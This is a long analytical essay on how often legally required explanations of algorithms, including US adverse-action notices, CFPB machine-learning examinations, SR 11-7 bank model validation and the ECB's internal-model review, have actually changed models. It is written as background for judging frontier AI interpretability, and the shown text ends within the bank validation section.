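# How often explanations of algorithms have changed decisions in regulated industries, and what that suggests for frontier AI interpretability

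## Explanation requirements and what it means to count their effects

An explanation requirement is a legal or supervisory duty to say why a model produced a result, or to show how the model works. A model here is any procedure that turns facts about a person, a loan or an image into a score or a classification, whether it is a paper points table or a neural network. Some of these duties are decades old. A US lender that refuses an applicant must state its reasons in an adverse-action notice. Banks have their models validated, which means reviewed by people independent of those who built them. Makers of medical devices describe their software to a regulator before they sell it. A public agency that uses a formula to cut someone's benefits may have to defend the formula in court.

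The usual argument for requiring explanations is that someone who has to explain a model may notice that it is wrong, and someone who receives the explanation may object. It is therefore fair to ask how often institutions that had to explain their models changed what they did because of the explanation.

The answer also matters for frontier interpretability, the effort to read the internal computations of the most capable AI models and learn what those computations represent and why the models act as they do. Much of the hope for this work depends on it revealing a bad model in time for somebody to stop or repair it. Lenders, banks, hospitals and welfare offices have been explaining models to people with power over those models for much longer than AI companies have.

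### Transparent models and post hoc explanations

The word "explanation" covers two different practices. Some institutions use a transparent model, such as a points table or a short list of rules, whose full workings a person can read and which needs no separate explanation. Others use a model that is too complex or too secret to read, and apply a second method afterwards to produce a post hoc explanation of its output.

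Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that institutions should prefer transparent models when the stakes are high. A post hoc explanation cannot match the original model in every case, because if it did, the explanation could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and the user does not know which cases those are.

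An explanation can also match a model's outputs but give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate the chance of a new arrest. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a simple approximation that uses race could reproduce the scores quite well even if COMPAS never uses race as an input. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made roughly this mistake when it fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS scores and then accused COMPAS of depending on race. The formula is secret, so Rudin could say only that the accusation may be false. This complicates counting the effects of explanations, because a mistaken explanation can cause a real change.

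Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models predict less well, at least for structured data with meaningful features. Part of the evidence comes from Rudin's own project to forecast failures in New York City's electrical grid from repair tickets, manhole inspections and cable accounts dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the competing algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. The larger gains came when the team used its results to find and correct errors in the data, and discovered that some of its assumptions about how the data arose were false. Explanation requirements are meant to prompt this kind of correction, but in this case no regulator had required an explanation, and the people reading the model were the people building it.

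### Heat maps, counterfactuals and Shapley values

Three post hoc methods come up often in regulated industries. One is the heat map, or saliency map, which colours the parts of an image that most affected the output. Rudin objects that the map shows only where those parts are, not how the model used them. For one photograph of a dog, the maps of evidence for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked essentially the same. Researchers often hide this problem by publishing only the map for the correct label, and a model that was always wrong could produce equally convincing maps.

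A counterfactual explanation states which facts would have had to be different, with everything else constant, for the result to change. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of an applicant who is told that they were refused a loan because their income was £30,000, and that they would have been approved at £45,000. The ideal counterfactual makes the smallest change that alters the result, but several different counterfactuals may help the applicant more, since people can change some facts about themselves and not others. Anyone who can run the model again with altered inputs can produce a counterfactual without examining the model's internals.

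Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactual explanations to help a person understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. All three aims serve the person affected by the decision. A lender with a badly built model could issue accurate counterfactuals for years, and the model would stay flawed unless enough applicants objected.

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used them to divide a model's output among its inputs. Suppose a lender's model puts the risk of default at 10% for an applicant with neither late payments nor high card use, 25% with late payments alone, 15% with high card use alone, and 40% with both. Having both factors raises the risk by 30 percentage points. The share of that increase attributed to late payments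 depends on which factor is added first, so the method averages over every order.

| Order of adding the factors | Points from late payments | Points from high card use |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments, then card use | 15 (from 10% to 25%) | 15 (from 25% to 40%) |
| Card use, then late payments | 25 (from 15% to 40%) | 5 (from 10% to 15%) |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 20 | 10 |

The shares of 20 and 10 points add up to the 30 points that needed explaining. For any number of factors the formula is

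$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

F is the full set of factors, S is any group of them that leaves out factor i, and f(S) is the model's output when only the factors in S are present. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which the factors that come before i are exactly those in S. With two factors, it is always one half.

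Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of shares, only this method meets three conditions: the shares add up to the output, an absent factor gets nothing, and a factor's share doesn't fall when the model changes to give that factor more effect. Their version starts from the model's average prediction, whereas the example above starts from an applicant with neither factor. The number of groups doubles with every factor added, so software approximates the sum, often by assuming that the factors are independent, which late payments and high card use seldom are.

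The same applicant could also ask for a counterfactual. Without the late payments, the model would have estimated 15% instead of 40%, a drop of 25 points, whereas the Shapley share was 20 points. Both figures correctly describe the model but measure different things, and neither shows whether 40% was a good estimate. Either explanation would give the applicant grounds to dispute the decision if the late payments belonged to a stranger with the same name. But if the model exaggerated the combined effect of the two factors for every customer, both explanations would reproduce the exaggeration.

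### Base rates and reference classes

How often explanations changed something is a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in a set of comparable cases, called the reference class. A base rate serves as a first estimate for a new case. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, distinguished base rates from information about the particular case. For a publisher guessing the sales of a new novel, the plot and the author's style are case information, and the sales of novels in general are base-rate information. People rely heavily on case information. In *On the Psychology of Prediction, No. 4*, Kahneman and Tversky reported studies in which both naive and statistically sophisticated subjects based their predictions on resemblance, with little regard for how common each outcome was.

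*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells the best-known illustration, a story of Kahneman's. Kahneman was on a team in Israel that expected to need between 18 and 30 months to write a new school curriculum. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert, who had not thought to consult this history until then, recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the rest had finished in under seven years. The team went ahead anyway and took eight years to finish the curriculum, which schools rarely used.

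Flyvbjerg, who studies the planning of large projects, turned the lesson into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The forecaster picks a class of similar past projects, finds the distribution of their results, and places the new project in that distribution. Kahneman and Tversky gave a rule for how much weight to give information about the particular case. Say an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, books of its type average 4,000, and the editor can tell which of two manuscripts will sell better 80% of the time. Twice 0.8, minus one, gives 0.6 as a rough index of predictive skill. The corrected forecast is 4,000 plus 0.6 times the difference of 8,000, or 8,800 copies. An editor who ranked manuscripts no better than chance should forecast 4,000 for every book.

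Reference class forecasting seems to work for construction projects. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* compared 107 major projects and found that the average overrun fell from 38% to 5% after the method was introduced. Some of that improvement may be mechanical, because the method raises the budget against which overruns are measured. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 papers and described several comparisons that favoured the method, including one of 420 completed buildings in Turkey. An Icelandic study found no clear reason to switch, possibly because the existing forecasts there were already accurate. The review also reports the criticism that the method uses past results to correct a forecast without identifying what caused them. A base rate for explanations has the same weakness. It could show that explanations rarely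 changed a model, but not whether this was because the explanations were poor or because the models were sound.

Choosing the class is harder. Flyvbjerg asks for one "broad enough to be statistically meaningful but narrow enough to be truly comparable", and those two demands conflict. The publisher could compare the new book with others by the same author, with others on the same topic, or with hardback novels in general, and might get three different forecasts. The probability of an event can change with how one classifies it, which philosophers usually regard as a problem for those who treat probability as a frequency. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of four other interpretations, including the one that treats probability as a degree of belief, face variants of the same problem. *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem* (2009),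 a law review article, raises the concern that each side in a court case can manipulate statistics by picking its own class. It proposes to settle the choice with model selection, the branch of statistics that compares rival models by how well they account for the data. That is sensible when there is plenty of data, but a few dozen court cases and regulatory files would not be enough.

The disagreement is sharpest over forecasts about new technology. The economist Robin Hanson argues that futurists should look for a class of similar past cases instead of trying to visualise outcomes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, replies that this leads to "reference class tennis", in which each side picks the class that suits it. *inside outside view*, an online summary of the dispute, describes the sort of experiment behind it. Students expected to finish their Christmas shopping four days before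 the holiday, or more than a week before if they had first pictured how they would do it. Both groups finished three days before. Past Christmases closely resemble the next one, but a frontier AI model has no such run of predecessors. The more a new case differs from past cases, relative to how much they differ from each other, the less their average helps to predict it.

Engineers who estimate the cost of fusion power plants face the same gap, since nobody has built a fleet of them. According to *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026), they assemble mixed reference classes from fission plants, large scientific facilities, space missions and transport projects. They accept that the pattern of risk may not transfer, because they have no other practical way to base the correction on data. A base rate for interpretability also has to come from a mixed class, drawn from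 credit, banking, medicine and welfare. It would be reasonable to restrict that class to complex models with post hoc explanations, or to cases where outsiders read the workings, and each restriction might well change the rate. The remedy is to record every case in enough detail that a reader who prefers another class can recalculate the rate.

### Coding the outcomes and the routes of discovery

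A fault in a credit score has little in common with a fault in a scan reader, but the two can be compared by what the institution did next. Kahneman and Tversky similarly noticed that development projects in different technologies can be compared by percentage overrun, though not usefully by cost. The institution's response always falls into one of five categories.

| Outcome | What the institution did | What counts as evidence |
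|---|---|---|
| Model stopped | Withdrew the model, or abandoned it before use | A court order, an announcement, or the developers' own account |
| Model changed | Kept the model after altering its data, inputs, formula or threshold | A record of the model before and after |
| Choice of model constrained in advance | Chose or ruled out a type of model because it would have to explain the results | A rule that excludes the alternative, or testimony from the people who chose |
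| Single decision corrected | Reversed or recalculated one person's result and left the model alone | A ruling or a successful appeal |
| No visible effect | Gave the explanation and carried on as before | No public trace of any other outcome |

COMPAS illustrates the last two rows, although it isn't included in any count on that basis. The score needs more than 130 inputs, and Rudin calculates that if clerks mistype 1% of them, over half of the forms will contain an error. When a defendant spots an error, correcting it changes only that defendant's score. Rudin also reports that three rules using only age and the number of past crimes predicted re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS did. The justice system kept moving towards proprietary scores even though this readable substitute was available.

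A case with several outcomes counts once, under the most far-reaching one. "No visible effect" means only that no effect appears in the public record, so this category is the most likely to shrink if the files became public.

The route of discovery is how people learned of a fault. Inspection means that someone read the model's rules, weights, formula or code. Post hoc explanation means that a heat map, a set of Shapley values or similar output pointed to the fault. An outcome audit compares the model's outputs with what later happened, or compares groups of people, without examining how the model works. The fourth route is complaint, press or litigation. Cases often involve more than one route. For example, when a lawsuit forces an agency to hand over a formula and an expert finds the mistake by reading it, the record lists both litigation and inspection. Only inspection and post hoc explanation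 count as uses of explanation. Where an institution constrained its choice in advance, there may have been no fault to discover, and the case then has no route.

### Limits on any count

Many of the cases needed to calculate a base rate are not public. Bank supervisors keep their findings about individual banks confidential, and companies rarely publish internal reviews. Suppose the public record held ten cases, six of which ended in a changed model, and another 90 reviews were unpublished. If none of the 90 changed anything, the true rate would be 6%. If all of them did, it would be 96%. Research on large projects has a similar problem, despite far better data. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (2026), a study of cost overruns, warns that projects in the wider population may have performed worse than those in its sample. Researchers can reasonably guess the direction of the bias in that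 case, but it is unclear for explanations, because a confidential file may record a fix to a model or contain only a form that nobody read.

The visible cases are also unrepresentative. Reporters, courts and academic journals focus on models that harmed people or nearly did, and hardly anyone writes up a routine review that found no problems. This probably inflates the share of stopped models and lowers the share with no visible effect. Kahneman and Tversky caution that experts who judge how predictable something is may mostly recall surprises, or memorable cases in which a strong first impression proved right. A list of cases built by asking specialists for examples will have the same bias.

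Even a complete list would not show how much the explanation contributed, because someone might have found the fault anyway. If an inspector uses an explanation to find an error in March that an outcome audit would have exposed in April, the explanation led to the error being found a month sooner. It contributed far more if the harm would have taken ten years to show up in the results, or if nobody was collecting results. The contribution is harder to judge in hindsight, since a fault tends to look obvious once someone has pointed it out. Rudin's grid team credits its readable models with exposing errors in the data, and may well be right, but no second team worked on the same data without reading the models. Measuring an explanation's contribution directly requires an experiment in which only some people get the explanation.

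## Reasons for refused credit in the United States

US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, which makes this one of the oldest explanation requirements that apply to statistical models. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 it extended the ban to race, national origin and other characteristics, and gave refused applicants a right to the lender's specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, governs the contents of the adverse-action notice sent to refused applicants. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, lenders that rely on a credit score must also disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it.

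The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the federal agency that now writes Regulation B. Its *Innovation spotlight*, an archived blog post for lenders interested in machine learning, describes the notices as serving "anti-discrimination, educational, and accuracy purposes". A lender that has to write down its reasons is less free to act on an illegal one. Applicants learn what to improve, and those given a reason that can't be right have cause to check their credit file for mistakes. None of these purposes requires checking whether the model predicts default well.

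### Choosing reasons from a scorecard

*Comment for 1002.9*, part of the CFPB's official comments on Regulation B, requires a lender's reasons for refusing credit to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender may not leave out a principal reason, although the comments say that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short, or "age of automobile" even if the applicant cannot see how a car's age relates to repaying a loan.

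A traditional scorecard awards points for each factor, adds them up and compares the total with a pass mark. Most refused applicants could have earned more points on nearly every factor, so the lender needs a way to decide which factors count as the reasons. The comments give two acceptable methods, both from 1982. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with an average and picks the factors with the largest shortfalls. One method uses the average for applicants who only just passed, and the other uses the average for all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if they produce similar results.

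The two averages can point to different reasons. Suppose the pass mark is 150 and an applicant scores 100.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 50 | 60 | 10 | 85 | 35 |
| Card use | 30 | 55 | 25 | 60 | 30 |
| Length of residence | 20 | 35 | 15 | 30 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 150 | 50 | 175 | 75 |

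Compared with people who just passed, this applicant lost the most points on card use, then on length of residence. Compared with all applicants, they lost the most on payment history, then on card use. A lender that lists two reasons would therefore include payment history under the second method but not the first, and both notices would comply with Regulation B. The applicant could not learn from either notice how to get approved. Matching people who just passed on card use would add 25 points, for a total of 125, which is still too low.

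Like counterfactuals and Shapley values, an accurate notice reproduces any mistake in the model. If a scorecard penalised short residence far too heavily, the lender might notice that reason appearing suspiciously often, but the comments contain no instruction to look for such patterns.

### Choosing reasons from a machine-learning model

A scorecard deducts the same number of points for a late payment whatever else is in the file, but in a machine-learning model the effect of one fact can depend on others. *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), by FinRegLab, a US nonprofit that researches financial technology, gives the example of a model in which late mortgage payments signal much more risk on a balance of $200,000 than on one of $50,000. The accurate reason for a refusal would then be the combination of late payments and a large balance. But a borrower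 who saw both factors on a notice might rush to pay down the mortgage and fall behind on other loans.

These models also use many overlapping inputs, such as separate counts of payments 30, 60 and 90 days late, and each may have only a small effect. Lenders often group related inputs under a broader "reason code", partly to make notices readable and partly to protect proprietary information. They can use post hoc tools, many of which calculate Shapley values, to find out which inputs mattered.

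Some of these tools work much better than others. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) tested tools from seven companies and several open-source ones in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a joint project of FinRegLab and Stanford researchers. The team built four models to predict default from US credit bureau records for 2009 to 2017. They ranged from a logistic regression with 44 inputs to a neural network with all 652. Four of the companies contributed six more models.

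Nobody has a list of the true reasons behind a complex model's output, so the team tested the tools indirectly. It took the inputs a tool identified as reasons for a refusal, changed them in the applicant's favour and measured how far the predicted risk fell. Then it did the same with inputs picked at random and with inputs closely correlated to the identified ones. It also checked whether other applicants with similar values on the identified inputs tended to fail. The best tools did well on both simple and complex models, while some did no better than random choice. The gap between the best and worst tools was larger on complex models. Even tools that relied on Shapley values varied in quality, apparently because companies implemented them differently. The better tools mostly gave similar results once the team grouped related inputs.

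The data provider had hidden the names of the inputs, so the team could not convert the results into reason codes or assess complete notices. The tests also compared the tools only with each other and with simple benchmarks. Still, they imply that a lender could buy an explanation tool whose reasons are no more related to the lender's decisions than random ones, and would not know this without testing the tool.

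### The January 2025 examinations

The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025) describes examinations of auto lenders and credit card lenders that used machine-learning models. Some of the auto lenders' models had more than a thousand inputs, many of them new to credit scoring. Examiners found that the lenders had not validated their methods for choosing the reasons on adverse-action notices. The CFPB did not report that any particular reason was wrong.

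Examiners also found that the auto lenders had no adequate process for reviewing inputs before adding them to a model. The lenders kept any input that supposedly improved accuracy, without requiring anyone to measure the improvement. They even kept inputs that their own analysis had identified as the most predictive of race or another protected characteristic. Examiners thought the large number of inputs would make it hard to tell whether one of them, or some combination, was standing in for race. This was the closest the examinations came to inspecting a model, but the examiners criticised the selection of inputs and the missing documentation, not anything they had seen a model do with an input.

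The most concrete finding about the card lenders came from statistical testing. Examiners compared underwriting and pricing results between groups and found that Black and Hispanic applicants did disproportionately worse than white applicants. Scoring models contributed to the disparities in several card products. The examiners then used open-source software to search for alternative models that kept each lender's type of algorithm and credit strategy. For most of the models they reviewed, they found alternatives that seemed able to reduce the disparities meaningfully while predicting about as well.

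| Finding | How examiners reached it | What they ordered | Lenders' response by January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto lenders had not validated how they chose reasons | Review of adverse-action procedures | Testing and validation of the method | Revised policies and sent validation reports |
| Auto lenders admitted inputs without proper review | Review of inputs and documentation | Review of inputs, and a search for less discriminatory models | Proposed new policies |
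| Card lenders' models contributed to racial disparities | Statistical comparison of outcomes | A search for less discriminatory models, with written business reasons | Began setting up a search process |

The notices played no part in discovering the disparities, and could hardly have done so, because each notice concerns one person. A Black applicant and a white applicant might both receive the reason "card use", and neither would know how often the model refused people like the other. Examining the notices did uncover a problem in how the lenders explained their decisions. The remedy was to check those explanations, which did not change the lending decisions.

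None of the three findings had led to a documented change in a credit model by the time the CFPB published them, so for now they all count as having no visible effect. The number of lenders involved is unclear because the CFPB protects their identities by writing "institutions" even when a finding may concern only one.

The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, a legal blog for the industry, complained that the CFPB still had not named a method for deriving reasons from machine-learning models. The complaint is fair, because lenders had to validate their explanations without an official standard for judging them.

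### Using explanations to reduce disparities

Explanations might still have helped the card lenders repair their models after the tests exposed the disparities. Lenders have traditionally tried to reduce a disparity by identifying the inputs that contribute most to it, then dropping or adjusting them. The FinRegLab and Stanford project also tested that approach. Some participating companies proposed dropping the inputs their tools had flagged, while others used automated methods to search for a fairer model.

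Dropping the flagged inputs made the models noticeably less accurate and barely fairer. The automated methods produced a range of models with smaller disparities and, generally, a smaller loss of accuracy. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022), in a short paper of the same title, attribute these better results to the automated methods considering a wider range of inputs and treating fairness as a goal from the start. One of these methods generated many versions of the model without explicitly using race in its search, and a separate compliance team could then choose among them.

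In these tests, even a tool that correctly identified the sources of a disparity did not show how to reduce it. This is a serious problem for the idea that explaining a model leads to a better one. But the companies followed their tools' results rather mechanically, and without the names of the inputs they could not apply much knowledge of lending. An experienced analyst with the full data might do better.

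Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, reached a more favourable result with a different use of explanations. In their theoretical model, a regulator wants fairer lending than the lender would choose, but can understand only a short summary of a complex model. The regulator can insist on a model simple enough to read in full. Alternatively, it can permit a complex model and restrict what the summary of it may look like. When regulator and lender disagree about the ideal predictions for the same population, the second policy is better for the regulator if

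$$\min_{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f_L(x)-f_R(x)-x_S'\beta)^2\bigr]\;<\;\min_{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f_R(x)-x_S'\beta)^2\bigr]$$

Here f_L(x) and f_R(x) are the predictions that the lender and the regulator would ideally make for an applicant with characteristics x. The summary uses only the few characteristics in x_S, with weights β that fit as closely as possible. The left side is the part of their disagreement that the summary misses, and the right side is the part of the regulator's ideal model that a simple model would miss. If the lender and the regulator disagree about only a few things that are easy to summarise, banning complex models reduces accuracy for little benefit.

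The economists then simulated both policies with the credit files of about 300,000 people who had opened a credit card in 2012. The lender's model used 518 variables and approved anyone whose predicted chance of repayment was at least 85%. The summary was a linear regression of the model's scores on five variables. A general summary used the five that best predicted repayment, while a targeted one used the five that best predicted whether an applicant belonged to a racial or ethnic minority. The regulator required the regression's coefficients to match target values. In one case, the coefficient linking past delinquency to predicted default had to fall from 0.256 to 0.143.

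| Policy | Gap in approval rates between majority and minority applicants |
|---|---|
| Complex model, no restriction | 4.5 percentage points |
| Simple model with five variables | about 3.5 points |
| Complex model, restricted through a general summary | 0.9 points |
| Complex model, restricted through a targeted summary | close to zero |

The simple model also predicted repayment considerably worse. A second simulation, in which the regulator wanted models that would hold up in a recession, again favoured complex models with restricted summaries over simple ones.

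These effects are large, but the simulated regulator had an unusual advantage. It set the target coefficients by first working out its own ideal model from the same data, using estimates of each borrower's ethnicity. A regulator that can do this could also compare approval rates directly, as the CFPB's examiners did. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess respond that outcomes take time to appear and that a bad result may reflect bad luck rather than a bad model. That is a good argument for checking in advance how a model would handle a recession, but it is weaker for approval gaps, which anyone with the data can measure as soon as the model has scored some applicants. Their restriction also has little in common with an adverse-action notice, which goes to one applicant and doesn't limit the model.

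### Effects on the choice of model

Defenders of the notice requirement often argue that most of its effect comes before any notice is sent. A lender that knows it will have to give reasons may avoid using a model it can't explain, and the notices would then have no bad model to reveal.

Some evidence from the industry supports this. Blattner and colleagues reported that many lenders had put off using machine learning, or had used it in forms that gave up much of its value, because they were unsure whether they could trust the models and comply with the rules. Some developers decide how transparent a model needs to be and then design it to fit. For instance, they may force predicted risk to move in only one direction as an input rises, so that an extra missed payment can never improve a score. The CFPB also acknowledged in its blog post that uncertainty about the rules might be slowing the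 adoption of AI in lending. It later added a correction stating that the law does not let lenders use technology for which they cannot provide accurate reasons, which, read literally, rules out some models altogether.

In the January 2025 examinations, auto lenders were using models with over a thousand inputs and had not validated the reasons they gave, so the duty to explain had evidently not kept them to simple models. Post hoc tools have probably weakened the duty's effect, because a lender can now choose a complex model first and add the explanations afterwards. Fair-lending law and supervisory guidance on models also push banks towards caution, and the testimony about cautious lenders is too general to separate these influences from that of the notices. The notice requirement has probably steered some lenders towards simpler or constrained models, but nobody has measured how many.

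Whether this is a benefit depends partly on how much accuracy lenders give up. Blattner and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The logistic regression scored 0.820 and the best complex models 0.871. However, all six of the companies' models scored between 0.844 and 0.871, including one that used only 20 inputs and a method designed for interpretability, and another that had the one-directional constraint just described. In this dataset, these two models scored at most 0.027 below the best one, which fits Rudin's argument that readable models need not predict much worse. The researchers warn that their models were far less refined than those that lenders actually use.

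A lender that keeps an older model because it is easier to explain may go on refusing people who would have repaid. According to FinRegLab, about 20% of US adults, and almost 30% of Black and Hispanic adults, have too little credit history for the most widely used scores. FinRegLab argues that machine learning combined with new kinds of data could help lenders assess many of them.

### Credit file errors and the Apple Card

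The case for the notices is stronger when it comes to correcting mistakes about individuals, because errors in credit files are common. In a study that the Federal Trade Commission sent to Congress in December 2012, 1,001 consumers reviewed their credit reports with a trained helper. About 26% found at least one potentially important error, and 21% got a credit bureau to change a report after they disputed it. A credit score changed for 13%, and about 5% moved into a better risk category. These people checked their reports because researchers asked them to, so the study shows how much a careful check can correct but not how often an adverse-action notice prompts one. Each correction also changes one person's data without changing the model.

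A well-known dispute over an unexplained credit decision began in November 2019, when the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Customer service staff could not tell the couple why. The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated Goldman Sachs, which issued the card. In March 2021, the department reported that it had analysed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants and found no unlawful discrimination against women, but it criticised the card's customer service and lack of transparency.

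A clear explanation at the start might have prevented the dispute. Regulation B did not necessarily require one, because someone who accepts a card with a low limit has not legally been refused credit. But explaining individual limits could not have settled whether the bank treated women worse in general, since each limit could have had a plausible reason while women still received lower limits than comparable men. The department answered that question by auditing outcomes. The inquiry revealed no fault in the model and led to no publicly documented change in it.

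### The rules since 2025

The CFPB had set out its position on complex models in two circulars. Under Circular 2022-03, a lender that used a complex algorithm to make credit decisions could not cite that complexity as an excuse for a missing or inaccurate reason. Circular 2023-03 covered the proper use of the CFPB's sample notice forms. The CFPB withdrew both circulars, along with dozens of other guidance documents, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025) on 12 May 2025. It gave the same general grounds for the whole list, which were that it now wanted guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, that it was cutting back enforcement, and that it did not think anyone had a strong enough interest in relying on the old documents. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

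The circulars interpreted a duty that comes from the Act, which still requires lenders to give specific reasons. In August 2026 the CFPB's official comments still required those reasons to be accurate and still contained the two comparison methods from 1982. But lenders no longer have an explicit official statement that these rules apply in full to complex algorithms, so they are under somewhat less pressure to validate post hoc explanations.

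The CFPB made a larger change on 22 April 2026, when it published a final rule amending Regulation B, effective 21 July. The rule removes liability for disparate impact, which arises when a neutral-looking practice harms one group disproportionately without sufficient business justification. The law firm Husch Blackwell's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), notes that the agency adopted its proposal unchanged after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The abstract of the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) also lists statements that discourage people from applying and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, but does not mention adverse-action notices.

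After the January 2025 examinations, the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor predicted that the CFPB's basic expectations would probably survive a change of administration, and the duty to give reasons has survived. But tests for disparate impact revealed the card lenders' disparities, and the CFPB no longer recognises disparate impact as a violation of the Act. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) notes that courts may disagree with that reading.

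## Bank model validation from 2011 to 2026

People who receive adverse-action notices have no power over a lender's model, but banks also explain their models internally to people who can block them. Since 2011, US supervisors have expected banks to support model validation with documentation detailed enough for an outsider to understand how each model works. This expectation extends well beyond credit scoring to include models that value securities, forecast losses or measure a bank's exposure to interest rates.

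### The 2011 guidance

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the guidance known as SR 11-7 in April 2011. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), a letter that passed the guidance on to banks in the western states, describes two main sources of model risk: errors in the model itself, and people using a sound model for the wrong purpose or misunderstanding its limits.

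Validation had three core elements. Reviewers assessed conceptual soundness by examining the model's design, its assumptions, and the evidence for the methods and variables its developers had chosen. Ongoing monitoring checked that the model still worked as intended when products, customers or markets changed. Outcomes analysis compared the model's forecasts with what happened. Banks were to review each model at least once a year.

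The first element is largely inspection and the third is an outcome audit. A bank that changes a model after validation may therefore be responding to what someone found by inspecting it, to wrong forecasts, or to both.

The guidance also called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed and objective people who can get a model changed. Effective challenge depended on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. For example, a reviewer would have poor incentives if their bonus depended on the model's launch, and would lack influence if the trading desk could ignore them. The OCC (2011) noted that validation could reduce model risk but not eliminate it, so banks should also consider limiting how they use a model, adjusting its output or relying partly on a different model.

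### Validating a machine-learning credit model

Suppose a bank builds a machine-learning model to predict which personal loans will default within two years. It trains the model on past loans and tests it on others it held back. On the accuracy scale used earlier, the existing scorecard gets 0.79 and the new model gets 0.91. An improvement that large should make a validator suspicious.

The validator calculates Shapley values for several thousand loans and ranks the inputs by their average effect. The top input is the date of the bank's last contact with the customer. Staff overwrite this field whenever they call someone, so for borrowers who defaulted it records calls from debt collectors. The model has learned from information that won't exist when a new customer applies, a fault called leakage. The model's accuracy falls to 0.83 without the field.

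Testing the model on the held-back loans could not have revealed this fault, because they contain the same overwritten field. It would have emerged only after launch, as new loans began to default. The explanation tool could save the bank months of bad lending, although a validator who read the definitions of all the input fields might have found the problem without it.

Next, the validator plots how predicted risk changes with the share of income that applicants spend on debt. One common method, partial dependence, gives every applicant the same debt share, leaves their other details alone, and averages the model's predictions:

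$$\bar f_j(v)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(v,\,x_{i,-j})$$

Here v is the value given to input j for every applicant, x with subscript i,−j is applicant i's other inputs, and n is the number of applicants. Repeating the calculation for several values of v produces a curve.

| Share of income spent on debt | Average predicted risk of default |
|---|---|
| 20% | 3% |
| 35% | 5% |
| 50% | 8% |
| 65% | 6% |

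The curve shows predicted risk falling at the highest debt levels, where it should rise. Loan officers used to approve heavily indebted applicants only if they had large savings, and the model has no data on savings, so it learned that very high debt is fairly safe. Checking the model against past outcomes would not expose this fault, because those borrowers did repay. The fault would cause problems once the bank used the model to approve heavily indebted people without savings.

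The developers could constrain the model so that predicted risk never falls as debt rises, but that would not supply the missing data. A validator with enough influence could also exercise effective challenge by barring the model from approving anyone above 50% without a human review.

Other faults would not show up in these tools. If the bank trained the model in years of low unemployment, every curve might look sensible even if the model predicted a 4% default rate and the actual rate was 6%. Only outcomes analysis would reveal that. The tools can also mislead, since partial dependence uses hypothetical applicants who could hardly exist, such as someone with very high debts and no credit cards. Because the quality of these tools varies so much, a validator has to check the tool as well as the model.

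### Faults that reviews are known to have caught

Little is known about how often validators find such faults in practice. Much of what they and software vendors publish about machine learning is demonstrations on public datasets or stories about unnamed clients. These show that explanation tools can catch leaked variables and implausible curves, but they are only anecdotes. No US agency publishes a count of models that banks changed or abandoned after validation.

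The best large-scale evidence comes from Europe, where large banks may use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold against possible losses. The European Central Bank reviewed these models between 2016 and 2021 and published the results in *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021). Its inspectors carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks and recorded more than 5,000 findings. The banks had to correct the problems, and the review added about €275 billion, or 12%, to the risk-weighted assets calculated by the models it covered. Risk-weighted assets determine how much capital a bank needs.

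That is strong evidence that determined outsiders with access to a bank's models will find faults and get them fixed. It is weaker evidence that explanation in particular leads to fixes, because the inspectors tested data and compared forecasts with outcomes as well as reading documentation and methods, and the totals do not separate the faults found in each way. Most of the models were also conventional statistical ones that did not need a post hoc explanation.

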